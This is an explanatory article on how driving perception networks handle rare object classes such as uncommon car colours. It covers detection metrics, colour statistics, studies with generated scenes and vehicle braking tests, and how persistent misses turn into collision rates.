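# Rare object classes in autonomous vehicle perception, such as uncommon car colours: finding, weighting and testing them

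## What a driving perception network does and what counts as a rare class

Most autonomous vehicle designs use a perception network to monitor the vehicle's surroundings. This neural network turns data from cameras, radar or lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance) into a list of objects, each with a class such as "car" or "pedestrian", a position and often a speed. Engineers train it on recorded driving scenes in which people have marked the objects and named their classes.

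Ordinary cars are common in these recordings, while ambulances, horse-drawn carts and bright pink hatchbacks appear rarely or never. Engineers use the term "long tail" for the many classes that are each rare but together occur often. A rare class is any group of objects that makes up a small share of the data, whether or not it has its own label. A network can do well on almost everything but badly on one such group, and the vehicle carrying the network, called the ego vehicle, may then hit an object in that group. Cars of uncommon colour are a convenient example because colour is easy to picture and several organisations count cars by colour.

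### From sensor frame to brakes

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical design as a chain of modules: sensing, localisation on a map, perception, prediction, planning and control. Suppose a car is stopped in the ego vehicle's lane, 80 metres ahead. The ego vehicle is travelling at 50 km/h and its camera delivers ten frames a second.

The perception network processes each frame and outputs candidate boxes, each with a class and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Software then discards the boxes that score below some threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, it discards a stopped car that scores 0.45, even though the network responded to the car. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) warn in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* against reading the score as a probability, because networks tend to be poorly calibrated and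 the usual score assumes a fixed set of classes, an assumption that fails on an open road.

Next, a tracker links detections across frames. Trackers typically wait for a few matching detections before they confirm an object, so that one false alarm does not trigger the brakes, and they keep tracking a confirmed object through a few frames without a detection. Abrecht and colleagues describe how detections can flicker even when the images hardly change, which makes tracking harder. A short gap does little harm, since the ego vehicle covers only 1.4 metres between frames. In a persistent miss, the network fails to detect the same object in frame after frame as the ego vehicle approaches, so the tracker has no detections to link.

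Once a track exists, the prediction module forecasts the car's position over the next several seconds, which in this case is where it already is. The planner computes a trajectory that ends behind the car, and the control layer converts that trajectory into brake commands. At a moderate deceleration of 4 m/s², the ego vehicle needs about 24 metres to stop. That leaves 56 metres, or some 40 frames, for the chain to produce a track before harder braking becomes necessary. Without a track, the planner treats the lane as empty unless another sensor or a separate check for free space reports the obstacle.

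The class label matters less here than the bounding box. If the network labels a stopped ambulance as a truck, the planner still stops behind it. Abrecht and colleagues likewise consider mistaking a person for road surface more safety-critical than mistaking a bus for a truck.

End-to-end driving networks replace some or all of this chain with one model trained jointly on the driving task. In the simplest version, the model takes in camera images and outputs steering and acceleration. Nebot and Berrio Perez identify Tesla's Full Self-Driving V12, released in 2024, as the turning point because it replaced thousands of lines of hand-written rules with a single network. Many other end-to-end systems keep more internal structure. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a survey by Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), discusses UniAD, a 2023 system that still performs detection, tracking,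 mapping and prediction, all organised around the final plan.

If a model outputs objects while it drives, an engineer can check whether it detected the stopped car. Some models use detection only as an extra training signal and drop it from the deployed system, and others never use it. With those models, the engineer can see a failure only in the trajectory, for example when the vehicle doesn't brake.

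Nebot and Berrio Perez are optimistic that end-to-end learning copes with the long tail, but they concede that a model trained to imitate human drivers can struggle where examples are sparse. They look to a second stage of training on rare and synthetic situations to fix this. Guan and colleagues add that compressing the scene into a small set of object descriptions, as some models do, may cause them to miss small obstacles and unusually shaped objects. Changing the architecture therefore does not by itself solve the problem of rare objects, and it can make failures harder to count.

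### Counting detections

To score a perception network, an engineer compares its boxes with the boxes that human annotators drew. Two boxes usually count as the same object if their intersection over union, the area they share divided by the area they cover together, reaches a set minimum. Suppose the annotator's box around the stopped car is 100 pixels wide and 50 high, and the network's box is the same size but 20 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 80 × 50 = 4,000 pixels and together cover 6,000, which gives 0.67. The car counts as detected if the benchmark's minimum is 0.5, but if the minimum is 0.7, the same output counts as two errors, a false detection and a miss.

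With the matching rule fixed, two ratios follow. Recall is the share of real objects that the network detects. Precision is the share of its detections that are correct. Both depend on the confidence threshold. Take a test set with five real cars, on which the network outputs six boxes, and lower the threshold one box at a time:

| Threshold | Newly admitted box | Precision so far | Recall so far |
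|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | correct | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/5 = 0.20 |
| 0.90 | correct | 2/2 = 1.00 | 2/5 = 0.40 |
| 0.80 | false | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/5 = 0.40 |
| 0.70 | correct | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/5 = 0.60 |
| 0.50 | false | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/5 = 0.60 |
| 0.40 | correct | 4/6 = 0.67 | 4/5 = 0.80 |

No box ever matches the fifth car. Average precision summarises the table in one number. In its simplest form, it is the mean of the precision values at the points where each real car is first matched, with zero for any car that is never matched: (1.00 + 1.00 + 0.75 + 0.67 + 0) / 5 = 0.68. Benchmarks differ in how they smooth the precision-recall curve, and some repeat the calculation at several overlap thresholds.

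A network gets a separate average precision for each class in the test set. Its headline score is usually the mean of these values, with every class weighted equally, however few objects it contains. If nine classes score 0.80 and ambulances score 0.10, the mean is (9 × 0.80 + 0.10) / 10 = 0.73.

These scores come from open-loop tests, which run the system on recorded data, so its outputs don't change what it receives next. The human driver who made the recording braked for the stopped car, so the next frame shows that car at a safe distance whether or not the network detected it. In a closed-loop test, the system's outputs move the vehicle, in a simulator or on a real road, and so determine what the system receives next. If the network misses the stopped car in such a test, the vehicle keeps getting closer to it. Some benchmarks combine features of both. NAVSIM, which Guan and colleagues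 class as non-reactive, evaluates plans on real recorded sensor data but without full interaction with other road users.

### Three kinds of rarity

Ambulances are rare, but if a dataset has an "ambulance" label, they are easy to find in the results because the class has its own average precision. In the example above, the network's failure on this class lowers the mean by seven points. But if the test set contains only eight ambulances, one more detection raises recall by 12.5 percentage points, so a good or bad score may depend heavily on luck.

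A pink car has no such entry. Annotators label it "car", usually without noting the colour, so its detections are counted with those of a very large number of other cars. A network could miss every pink car and the mean over classes would hardly change. Abrecht and colleagues mention both cases, writing that some classes, or some "variants of the same object class", may appear so rarely that the detector cannot match its usual accuracy on them. An engineer can check ambulances by reading the results class by class, but to check pink cars, someone must first suspect that colour matters and then find out which cars are pink.

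Other objects are missing from the training data altogether. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of the electric scooter, whose arrival nobody foresaw. Many detection datasets contain no scooter riders, and a network trained on them would generally classify a rider as a pedestrian. That label is tolerable for locating the rider but poor for predicting their motion, because a scooter moves much faster than a pedestrian. Test data from the same period would contain no scooters either, so neither the mean score nor any single class score could reveal the missing class.

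Whether an object is rare in this sense depends on the training set as much as on how often the object appears on the street. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann, 2025) defines a corner case as a sample whose probability under the training data is close to zero, and distinguishes unknown variants of known categories from unknown categories. An engineer can therefore eliminate a corner case by adding suitable training data. The paper also objects to defining corner cases by example. One earlier scheme listed the traffic jam as an anomaly, although the automated driving systems that BMW and Daimler then sold worked only in traffic jams.

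What counts as a rare class also depends on the label list. In a dataset without an ambulance label, ambulances are grouped with trucks and vans, just as pink cars are grouped with all other cars under the label "car". Adding a colour label makes the pink cars identifiable. This affects which research is useful. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, connect rarity in perception with three established problems: imbalanced classification, few-shot learning (learning a class from a handful of examples) and open-set recognition (noticing that an object belongs to no known class). The standard forms of the first two start from labelled classes, so they suit ambulances better than pink cars. Liu and Feng also report that most image studies deal with imbalances of around a hundred to one, whereas safety-critical driving situations may involve a million to one.

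### How uncommon an uncommon colour is

Paint manufacturers publish the most widely used colour statistics. For 2025, Axalta reported that 29 percent of cars worldwide were white, 23 percent black, 22 percent grey and 7 percent silver. The remaining 19 percent included 6 percent blue. BASF (2024) gave a finer breakdown for 2023, with blue at 8 percent, red at 4, green at 2, and beige, brown, orange, yellow and violet at 1 percent each. Pink does not appear in that list. BASF (2026) reported that by 2025 red had fallen to 3 percent and green was the fastest-growing colour outside the greyscale.

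These reports cover newly built cars. An ego vehicle also encounters older cars, so a count of cars in use is closer to what its cameras record. SMMT, the British motor industry's trade association, counted 36,676,185 cars in use in the UK in 2025, with an average age of 9.7 years. Of these, 20.3 percent were black. Pink was the rarest colour, with 24,594 cars, or about 1 in 1,490. If pink cars were spread evenly, a vehicle that passed 1,000 different cars a day would pass about two pink ones every three days, and a dataset of 100,000 different British cars would contain about 67 pink cars.

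Among new cars the unusual colours are scarcer still. SMMT published registrations by colour for 2025, and its figure for grey implies a total of about 2.02 million:

| Colour of new UK cars, 2025 | Registrations | Roughly one car in |
|---|---|---|
| Grey | 558,050 | 4 |
| Green | 99,793 | 20 |
| Yellow | 10,725 | 190 |
| Brown | 4,027 | 500 |
| Cream | 3,215 | 630 |
| Maroon, pink and turquoise together | 342 | 5,900 |
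| Turquoise alone | 12 | 168,000 |

"Uncommon" can therefore mean one car in twenty or one in a hundred thousand, and a dataset with plenty of green cars may have no turquoise ones. How rare a colour is also varies by region. Axalta found orange and purple rising to 2 percent in Asia, so some colours would appear far more often there than in the data of a network trained on British recordings.

Colour also varies with the type of car. SlashGear's *The '90s Vs Today* reports an analysis by the car-search site iSeeCars of more than 22 million used cars sold in the United States. Among all cars of model year 2025, 80.4 percent were black, grey, silver or white, compared with 63.6 percent of sports cars. Purple accounted for 1.8 percent of sports cars. If a network often missed purple cars, an engineer would need to check whether it was missing low, wide cars of any colour.

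### Rare, hard to detect, dangerous to miss

How rare an object is, how hard it is to detect and how serious a miss would be vary separately, though discussions of the long tail often conflate them. A vintage bus parked behind a fence in full daylight is rare, but it is large and plainly visible, and the ego vehicle will not go near it. An ordinary grey car 200 metres away on a parallel road, half hidden by a hedge, is common and missing it has no consequence, but it is hard to detect because it covers few pixels. A white car 30 metres ahead in the ego vehicle's lane at noon is common and easy to detect, but missing it would probably cause a collision.

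Schmidt and colleagues make a similar distinction about the pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked car, a standard example in lists of corner cases. They call it risky but known. The training data contain many pedestrians, and the difficulty comes from the blocked view and the short time to react. A planner that slows down near parked cars may help more than adding pedestrian images to the training data.

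Safety engineers commonly combine frequency and harm by multiplying exposure by severity. Exposure is how often the ego vehicle meets a class in a situation where it must react, which is much less often than such objects pass its cameras. Abrecht and colleagues note that standard training and average metrics reflect frequency through the make-up of the data, but give a distant object the same weight as a near one. They add that a rare, high-severity event can matter as much to safety as a frequent, low-severity one.

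Colour statistics measure only how rare pink cars are. The danger of missing one depends on where it is and how fast the ego vehicle is approaching, as with a grey car. Experiments are needed to determine whether pink paint also makes a car harder to detect.

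## Whether colour and surface appearance change detection

A camera-based detector might do worse on pink cars because its training data contain very few of them, so it may have learned to associate cars with white, black or grey. It might also do worse in scenes where pink contrasts poorly with the background. If scarcity in the training data is the main cause, detection should get worse as colours get rarer, but if contrast is the main cause, the worst colour will vary with the scene and may well be a common one, such as white on snow.

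### Colour in the public driving datasets

The obvious check is to sort the cars in a recorded dataset by colour and compare recall, but someone first has to label the colours. Fernández Llorca, Frau and colleagues (2023), in *Attribute Annotation and Bias Evaluation in Visual Datasets for Autonomous Driving*, did this for about 50,000 vehicles in three public datasets: KITTI from the Karlsruhe area, BDD100K from several American cities, and nuImages from Boston and Singapore. These are the shares they found, in percent:

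| Vehicle colour | KITTI | BDD100K | nuImages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 31.3 | 28.1 | 20.4 |
| Grey | 22.8 | 23.0 | 22.8 |
| White | 20.0 | 23.0 | 26.0 |
| Red | 7.5 | 4.2 | 5.4 |
| Blue | 5.8 | 2.1 | 4.4 |
| Yellow | 2.8 | 5.5 | 2.8 |
| Green | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Other | 1.3 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| Unknown | 10.1 | 11.6 | 15.5 |

Black, grey and white vehicles make up 69 to 74 percent of each dataset's vehicles. Yellow vehicles are about twice as common in BDD100K as in the other two datasets, presumably because it includes New York taxis.

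The annotators used eight colour categories, because finer ones led to more disagreement. Pink, purple, orange and brown all fall under "other", so the results do not show pink separately. Even with eight categories, when five annotators labelled the same 3,000 or so vehicles, all five chose the same colour for only 47 percent. Many of the disagreements involved labels such as "unknown", which annotators used for badly lit vehicles. Excluding those labels, all five agreed on about 75 percent.

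The annotators also skipped every vehicle whose box covered fewer than 8,000 pixels. The stopped car in the earlier example would have been too small, since its box of 100 by 50 pixels covers only 5,000. The colour labels therefore describe mostly large, nearby vehicles, which detectors are least likely to miss.

Fernández Llorca and colleagues did not run detectors on the labelled vehicles, but they name that as future work. They planned to label 30,000 vehicles from BDD100K, which would put about 350 in the "other" group. If a detector finds 90 percent of these, the standard error of that figure is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 350), or 1.6 percentage points, so a drop of five points would stand out. At the British rate of one car in 1,490, about 20 of the 30,000 vehicles would be pink. The standard error for pink vehicles alone would be 6.7 points, so an engineer could not distinguish a fall from 90 to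 80 percent from chance.

### Generated cars in eleven colours

Boreiko, Hein and Metzen (2024), in *Identification of Fine-grained Systematic Errors via Controlled Scene Generation*, made up for the shortage of unusual cars by generating them. Their method, BEV2EGO, searches for systematic errors, which are failures that recur whenever certain attributes appear together.

Each scene starts as a plan of a crossroads seen from above. The program places one car at a random position and angle, then a second car close to it, facing roughly the same way or the opposite way. For each car it randomly picks a size, one of eleven colours and one of five types: coupe, sedan, SUV, sports car or "smart car" (a very small city car). It also picks one of six backgrounds, such as a forest or a snowy street.

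A pinhole-camera calculation turns the plan into a view from the road, in which a car twice as far away appears half as tall. The calculation also corrects the angle at which the camera sees each car, because a car to the left or right of the camera shows more of its side than the same car straight ahead. Image models then generate a picture of each car at the right angle, and another model paints the road and background around the two cars. This last model receives a mask that marks the road. An earlier version without this mask sometimes placed cars on trees or in the sea.

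Boreiko and colleagues made 1,200 scenes and generated the surroundings of each one nine times, using nine random seeds. The cars stay the same across the nine images, while incidental details of the surroundings change. A detector may fail on one image because of a detail in the background, but if it fails on most of the nine, the controlled attributes are a more likely cause.

Their score builds on this idea. For each image, take the highest confidence that the detector gives to the label "car", counting only boxes that overlap the true one by a set minimum. With c₁ to c₉ as the values for the nine images, the score at that minimum is

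1 − median(c₁, …, c₉).

Suppose the nine confidences are 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.88, 0.85, 0.40, 0.10, 0 and 0. The median is 0.85, so the score is 0.15, written as 15. The score would be the same if the four poor images also had confidences of 0.85. If the 0.85 fell to 0.40, the median would be 0.40 and the score would rise to 60. The full version averages over ten overlap minimums, but the results by colour use only the 0.5 minimum.

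Boreiko and colleagues interpret the score as the probability that no adequate box carries the label "car", so a higher score is worse. The score is not a miss rate, because it also depends on the detector's confidence. An average of 25 could come from a detector that found every car with a confidence of 0.75, or from one that missed a quarter of them outright and was certain of the rest. With a confidence threshold of 0.5, the first detector would miss no cars.

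They ran ten detectors on the scenes. The table gives the average score over all ten for each colour and type, with an unweighted mean of the five types added on the right.

| Colour | Coupe | Sedan | SUV | Sports car | Smart car | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 24.4 | 38.1 | 25.7 | 30.5 | 32.7 | 30.3 |
| Black | 24.2 | 28.4 | 21.8 | 39.8 | 28.2 | 28.5 |
| Orange | 21.9 | 31.2 | 28.9 | 31.4 | 27.5 | 28.2 |
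| Brown | 27.0 | 24.8 | 22.5 | 32.3 | 29.9 | 27.3 |
| Yellow | 22.3 | 26.5 | 25.0 | 30.7 | 28.4 | 26.6 |
| Green | 24.1 | 29.6 | 20.1 | 28.2 | 30.9 | 26.6 |
| Purple | 19.5 | 23.5 | 21.0 | 31.1 | 31.1 | 25.2 |
| Pink | 19.6 | 23.9 | 18.4 | 27.1 | 33.8 | 24.6 |
| Red | 19.1 | 24.8 | 22.1 | 26.1 | 25.6 | 23.5 |
| Grey | 20.6 | 20.5 | 21.5 | 27.6 | 21.8 | 22.4 |
| Blue | 22.9 | 18.0 | 18.1 | 26.1 | 24.7 | 22.0 |

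The order of the colours does not follow their rarity. White, the most common colour for new cars worldwide, has the worst mean, while grey, which is nearly as common, has almost the best. The worst colour is different for each of the five car types: brown for coupes, white for sedans, orange for SUVs, black for sports cars and pink for smart cars. Pink coupes and pink SUVs are among the easiest cars in the table to detect.

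Shape has a steadier effect than colour. Sports cars score worse (higher) than coupes in all eleven colours. Purple sports cars score 31.1, close to the average of about 30 for sports cars of every colour, while purple coupes score 19.5, so the high score reflects the shape more than the colour. Background matters about as much as colour. Coupes average 27.8 on a highway and 17.9 on a snowy street.

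Small gaps in the table mean little. The 1,200 scenes contain 2,400 cars, or about 44 for each of the 55 combinations of colour and type, and Boreiko and colleagues give no margins of error for the averages. If the scores of individual cars have a standard deviation of 30 points, which is only a guess, the standard error is about 4.5 points for an average over 44 cars and about 6.4 points for the difference between two such averages. Averaging over ten detectors reduces this error little because all ten processed the same images. The gap of 4.8 points between white and pink coupes could easily be chance. The gap of 20 points between white and blue sedans is harder to dismiss, although comparing the extremes of 55 noisy averages will produce some large gaps by chance.

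Boreiko and colleagues also changed the colour of single cars and left the rest of the scene alone. In one scene by a lake, the detector Faster R-CNN misclassified a black sports car, partly hidden by a green SUV, as a boat. With the car in another colour, the detector labelled it correctly with high confidence. Other detectors' errors disappeared when a pink car was changed to red or a white one to grey. These swaps isolate colour better than the table does, and they show that colour can determine whether a detector recognises a car that is already difficult to identify. But the researchers chose these examples because a detector had failed on them, so the examples don't show how often colour makes the difference.

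Results on generated images may not carry over to photographs. Boreiko and colleagues checked this by cutting cars out of real photographs and sliding one in front of another, which gave 600 frames on six backgrounds. They then compared how the score changed in the real and generated images as more of a car was hidden. The rank correlation between the two, where 1 would mean exactly the same order, was 0.91 for five of the detectors and 0.66 for all ten. This supports using the generated scenes to test occlusion, but the check didn't vary colour. The image generators probably learned from few pink smart cars, so the poor score for that combination may partly reflect an odd-looking picture.

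The ten detectors date from 2023 or earlier, and eight were trained on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. The other two, OneFormer and Mask2Former, were trained on street scenes and are closer to what a vehicle would use. OneFormer's mean over the five types is 9.0 for pink cars and 10.8 for white ones, while Mask2Former's is 8.7 for pink and 18.9 for white. The experiment therefore gives good reason to doubt that rare colours are generally harder to detect, but it cannot establish the miss rate of a current production network on real pink cars. Other researchers have used different image generators to search for such errors, or have varied the colours of cars in simulated crashes.

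### Dark paint and lidar

There is a physical reason to expect colour to affect lidar detection, because lidar relies on echoes of near-infrared light, typically at a wavelength of 905 or 1,550 nanometres. *Unsettled Topics Concerning Coating Detection by LiDAR in Autonomous Vehicles*, a report from the engineering society SAE, states that dark colours can absorb up to 95 percent of this light, while white cars reflect it well.

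In a simple model of lidar, a surface that scatters light evenly and is wider than the beam returns power proportional to ρ/R², where ρ is the share of light it reflects and R is its distance. The maximum detection range is therefore proportional to √ρ. If white paint reflects 80 percent of the light and black paint 5 percent, white paint has √16 = 4 times the range, so a lidar that can just detect a white panel at 200 metres can detect a black one only within 50. That leaves enough room to stop from 50 km/h, where moderate braking takes 24 metres, but not from 100 km/h, where it takes about 96.

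Real cars are easier for lidar to detect in some respects, since number plates and lamps return much more light than dark paint does. But glossy paint acts partly as a mirror, so a panel at an angle directs most of its reflection away from the sensor. *Improvement of Black Car Paint for Enhanced Visibility to LiDAR Systems*, an SAE paper that tests metal particles as a paint additive, warns that black cars can become invisible to lidar in certain orientations.

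Black is difficult for lidar, but it is one of the most common car colours. Training sets already contain plenty of black cars, and adding more would not recover reflections that never reached the sensor. Pink paint usually contains a lot of white pigment and probably reflects near-infrared light well. However, visible colour is only a rough guide to reflectance, because gloss and special-effect pigments also affect the lidar return, according to the SAE report. A paint's reflectance at the lidar's wavelength is therefore more useful to an assessor than its colour name.

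### Clothing and emergency braking

Tests with complete vehicles show that an object's surface appearance can determine whether a production car brakes for it. The available examples used clothed mannequins at night, not painted cars.

In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) tested three small SUVs from 2023 for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded American body. All three used forward-facing cameras, and two also had radar. Each car approached a crosswalk at 25 mph (40 km/h) while an adult mannequin crossed from the left or the right. The mannequin wore black clothes, white clothes, a reflective running jacket over black, or black clothes with reflective strips on the limbs and joints. The crosswalk was unlit, lit to 10 lux, or lit to the 20 lux that American federal guidance recommends.

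The Honda CR-V hit the mannequin in 84 percent of its 55 runs, the Mazda CX-5 in 88 percent of 59 and the Subaru Forester in 2 percent of 53, which is a single collision. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) gives the average reduction in speed before impact. With low beams, the Honda and Mazda achieved the following:

| Car | Crosswalk lighting | Black | White | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips |
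|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V | 10 lux | 9% | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V | 20 lux | 39% | 62% | 0% | 0% |
| Mazda CX-5 | None | 30% | 38% | 53% | 0% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 10 lux | 31% | 33% | 58% | 0% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 20 lux | 84% | 32% | 62% | 0% |

Reflective strips on the joints help human drivers recognise a walking person, but neither car slowed for a mannequin wearing them. At 20 lux, the Mazda slowed by 84 percent for a mannequin in black but not at all once strips were added. White clothes made the Honda slow much more once there was some light, but made little difference to the Mazda. The effect of lighting was also irregular, since the Honda slowed more for white clothes at 10 lux than at 20.

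Each figure comes from at most six runs, and Kidd and Spivey did no significance tests, so the smaller differences may be noise. The zeros for the strips are more convincing because they recur at every light level in both cars. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the strips may have broken up the human outline that the systems use to detect pedestrians. They cannot confirm this because, from outside the car, failing to detect the mannequin looks the same as detecting it and not braking.

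Test organisations dress their mannequins to a standard specification, so a manufacturer may end up with a system that works for that outfit and few others. IIHS used a black shirt and blue trousers in its regular ratings, where the CR-V had earned an "advanced" rating at night. An assessor who tests with only one grey car risks the same problem.

Results varied similarly among newer cars. AAA (2025), the American motoring association, ran comparable tests with a 2024 Honda Accord and three 2025 models, the Toyota Camry, Chevrolet Malibu and Tesla Model 3. The cars avoided the pedestrian target in 60 percent of night runs, up from none in AAA's 2019 tests. High-visibility clothing that met Class 3 of the American standard, as worn by roadside workers, did not reduce avoidance by day, when the cars avoided 95 percent of collisions. AAA reports that the clothing's effects at night ranged from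 better avoidance to complete loss of detection.

These tests show that a system that handles a usual surface can fail on an unusual one, and that the effect may appear in one vehicle but not another. To study car colour, an assessor could run the same kind of test with a full-size dummy car in several colours, which would cover the cameras, headlights, tracker and brakes. With only a few runs per condition, however, such a test would reveal only large effects.

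### Emergency lights on cars of different colours

A vehicle's appearance can also change from moment to moment. Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025), in *PaniCar*, started from sixteen documented crashes in which Teslas with Autopilot engaged hit parked emergency vehicles. They fixed red and blue emergency lights to a white Honda Civic and filmed it through the front camera of a 2023 Tesla Model 3, for fifteen seconds with the lights off and fifteen with them on. They ran open-source detectors on the frames.

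With the flashing lights off, confidence that the object was a car stayed above 0.9. With them on, it fluctuated and fell below 0.4 in three of the detectors, including YOLOv9 from 2024. The SSD detector gave 0.98 for a frame without flashing and 0.03 for a frame with it. In a separate recording with blue lights, confidence rose and fell about 1.3 times a second, the same rate that a light sensor measured from the lamps. The flashes spread glare across the image and change the car's recorded colours. In daylight, confidence stayed high.

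At ten frames a second, one such cycle lasts about eight frames, so the detection flickers rather than failing persistently. Feldman and colleagues tried three trackers, which should bridge such gaps, but none made up for the lost detections. They did not have access to Tesla's own detector and caution that their findings may not explain the crashes. They also built a remedy that removes the glare before a second, retrained detector processes the image. It raised average confidence by 0.20 for two of the detectors tested.

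In an appendix to the paper on car colour, Feldman and colleagues filmed a white and a silver Toyota RAV4, a yellow Fiat Panda and a red Peugeot 207 in the dark from five metres away, all with flashing lights. Detection confidence pulsed about 1.3 times a second for every car. None of the four colours therefore prevents the effect, but the appendix does not show whether one colour is harder to detect than another, because it compares the rhythm of the confidence and not its level. Only the two Toyotas share a body shape, and both are in common colours. The main experiment matters more for rare classes, since it shows that a network might recognise a parked ambulance by day but fail to detect it at night once its lights are on.

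### Changing only the colour

An engineer who suspects that a car's colour affects detection can take real images of a grey car, recolour the car digitally and run the detector on both versions. This combines the realism of recorded images with the control of generated ones, since position, shape, distance and background are identical within each pair. Only the pairs on which the two results differ are informative about the effect of colour.

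Suppose that in 1,000 pairs, the detector finds only the grey car 30 times and only the pink car 10 times. Recall is then two percentage points lower for the pink cars. If colour made no difference, each car would be the one missed in about 20 of the 40 disagreements, with a standard deviation of √40 / 2, or about 3.2. A count of 30 is more than three standard deviations above 20, so chance is an unlikely explanation. If the engineer compared unrelated grey and pink cars at a recall of about 90 percent, they would need roughly 4,600 of each to be equally certain, and the public datasets contain far fewer pink cars than that.

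The recolouring may itself reduce recall, so the engineer needs a control in which the same software turns grey cars silver or white. If recall falls as much on those versions as on the pink ones, the editing is the cause. Repeating the comparison for small, distant and partly hidden cars also helps, because Boreiko and colleagues found their clearest colour effects on cars that were already hard to recognise. Digital recolouring can't test lidar, so testing it requires measurements of real paint.

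## Why a high average score can coexist with collisions

A detector's lower recall on cars of a rare colour may barely change its average score and yet cause collisions, or it may cause none. The calculations below use invented but plausible numbers to show what determines whether collisions occur.

### A small group in a large average

A test set might contain 10,000 cars, of which 100 have a rare colour. If the network detects 99 percent of the ordinary cars (9,801 of 9,900) but only 50 of the rare ones, overall recall is 98.51 percent (9,851 of 10,000). Fixing the fault completely, so that recall on the rare colour is also 99 percent, would raise overall recall to only 99.00 percent.

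If a group makes up a share p of the test set and its recall is g points below that of the other cars, it lowers overall recall by p × g points. Here that is 0.01 × 49, or 0.49 points. At the British rate of one pink car in 1,490, a network that missed every pink car would lose less than 0.07 points. Averaging over classes makes the loss smaller still. If "car" is one of ten classes, a half-point loss in that class lowers the mean by 0.05 points.

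The engineer could gain the same half point without fixing the fault, by raising recall on ordinary cars from 99 to 99.5 percent, which also adds about 50 detections. Someone who compares two versions of the network by overall recall cannot tell which improvement the engineer made.

The list of misses is more useful than the average score. The network misses 99 ordinary cars and 50 rare ones, so the rare cars, which are 1 percent of the total, account for about a third of the misses. The engineer will notice this only after recording the colours of the missed cars.

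### Misses that persist

Test-set recall is measured on single frames, but whether a car collides depends on a sequence of them. Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) and a stopped car in its lane becomes visible at 60 metres. Firm braking at 6 m/s² takes 15² / (2 × 6) = 18.75 metres, so the ego vehicle can travel 41.25 metres, or 2.75 seconds, before it must brake. A camera running at ten frames a second captures about 27 frames in that time.

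Two networks with a recall of 50 percent on such frames get the same score in a frame-by-frame test, but can lead to very different numbers of collisions. If one network misses a car in each frame independently with probability 0.5, it misses the car in all 27 frames with probability 0.5²⁷, or about 7 times in a billion. If the other detects half of the cars in every frame and never detects the rest, the ego vehicle hits half of the cars.

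Real networks fall somewhere between these extremes. A simple model assumes that a miss follows a miss with probability a, and that a detection follows a detection with the same probability. Frame recall is then 50 percent whatever the value of a, and the chance of missing all 27 frames is 0.5 × a²⁶:

| Chance that a miss follows a miss | Average run of misses | Cars missed in all 27 frames |
|---|---|---|
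| 0.5 | 2 frames | 7 in a billion |
| 0.8 | 5 frames | 0.15% |
| 0.9 | 10 frames | 3.2% |
| 0.99 | 100 frames | 38% |
| 1 | never ends | 50% |

If a car's paint or body shape causes the misses, they may well last for many consecutive frames, because neither changes during the approach, whereas flashing lights produce gaps of a few frames. But the car also covers more pixels as the ego vehicle gets closer, so a network that misses it at 60 metres could well detect it at 40.

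The figure of 7 in a billion assumes that one detection is enough to trigger braking, but many trackers require more. For *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) built driving software that passes an object to the planner only after tracking it for four consecutive frames. At 50 percent recall, even if misses are independent, a tracker that needs four detections in a row fails to confirm about 40 percent of the cars within 27 frames. A tracker that accepts any four detections among the 27 frames fails for about 25 cars in a million. At 90 percent recall, the four-in-a-row rule fails for only about 4 cars in 100,000.

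Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Perception Errors Towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, tested the effect of persistence in simulation. They removed the perception network from Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, and gave the planner the true list of objects with artificial errors added. The ego vehicle approached a moving vehicle and followed it to a red light, at average speeds of 7, 10 or 15 m/s. A two-state model like the one above made the lead vehicle disappear from the list and reappear. The researchers varied the share of time it was missing and the average gap length, up to ten seconds, and ran every setting at least 30 times.

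Collisions became less common as the detection rate rose to about 75 percent, but higher rates brought no further improvement. The length of the gaps in detection had a much larger effect. Even with a low detection rate, the ego vehicle could avoid a collision if the gaps were short enough. But the lead vehicle was always in the ego vehicle's path. When a pedestrian crossed the road instead, frequent brief losses of the track were dangerous because each loss reset the estimate of the pedestrian's speed. As the chance of losing the track approached 50 percent per frame, the planner could no longer predict the pedestrian's path and did not brake.

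An assessor needs to know how often the perception system misses an object for a given number of consecutive frames. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a case with a stopped car ahead in which the tracker drops the car after nine consecutive misses and five more lead to a crash, so the dangerous event is a run of 14. *The missing link* (2021), which sets out how to argue that a perception component is safe enough, calls for an explicit expression linking the probability of such a run to the probabilities of errors in single frames. The expression has to vary with conditions, since a shared cause such as rain or snow can produce a series of errors. A rare colour can do the same, so multiplying single-frame miss rates would badly underestimate the risk.

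### From missed cars to collisions per kilometre

The remaining factor is exposure. Suppose the ego vehicle meets one stopped car in its lane per 1,000 km, under the conditions described above. One percent of these cars have the rare colour, and the network persistently misses half of those. One encounter in 200 then ends in a collision, or one collision per 200,000 km.

A test vehicle that covers 20,000 km has about a one-in-ten chance of such a collision. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles, each driving 50,000 km a year, would have about 250 a year. For pink cars at the British rate, with the same 50 percent miss rate, the distance per collision is about 3 million km, or about 17 collisions a year for this fleet.

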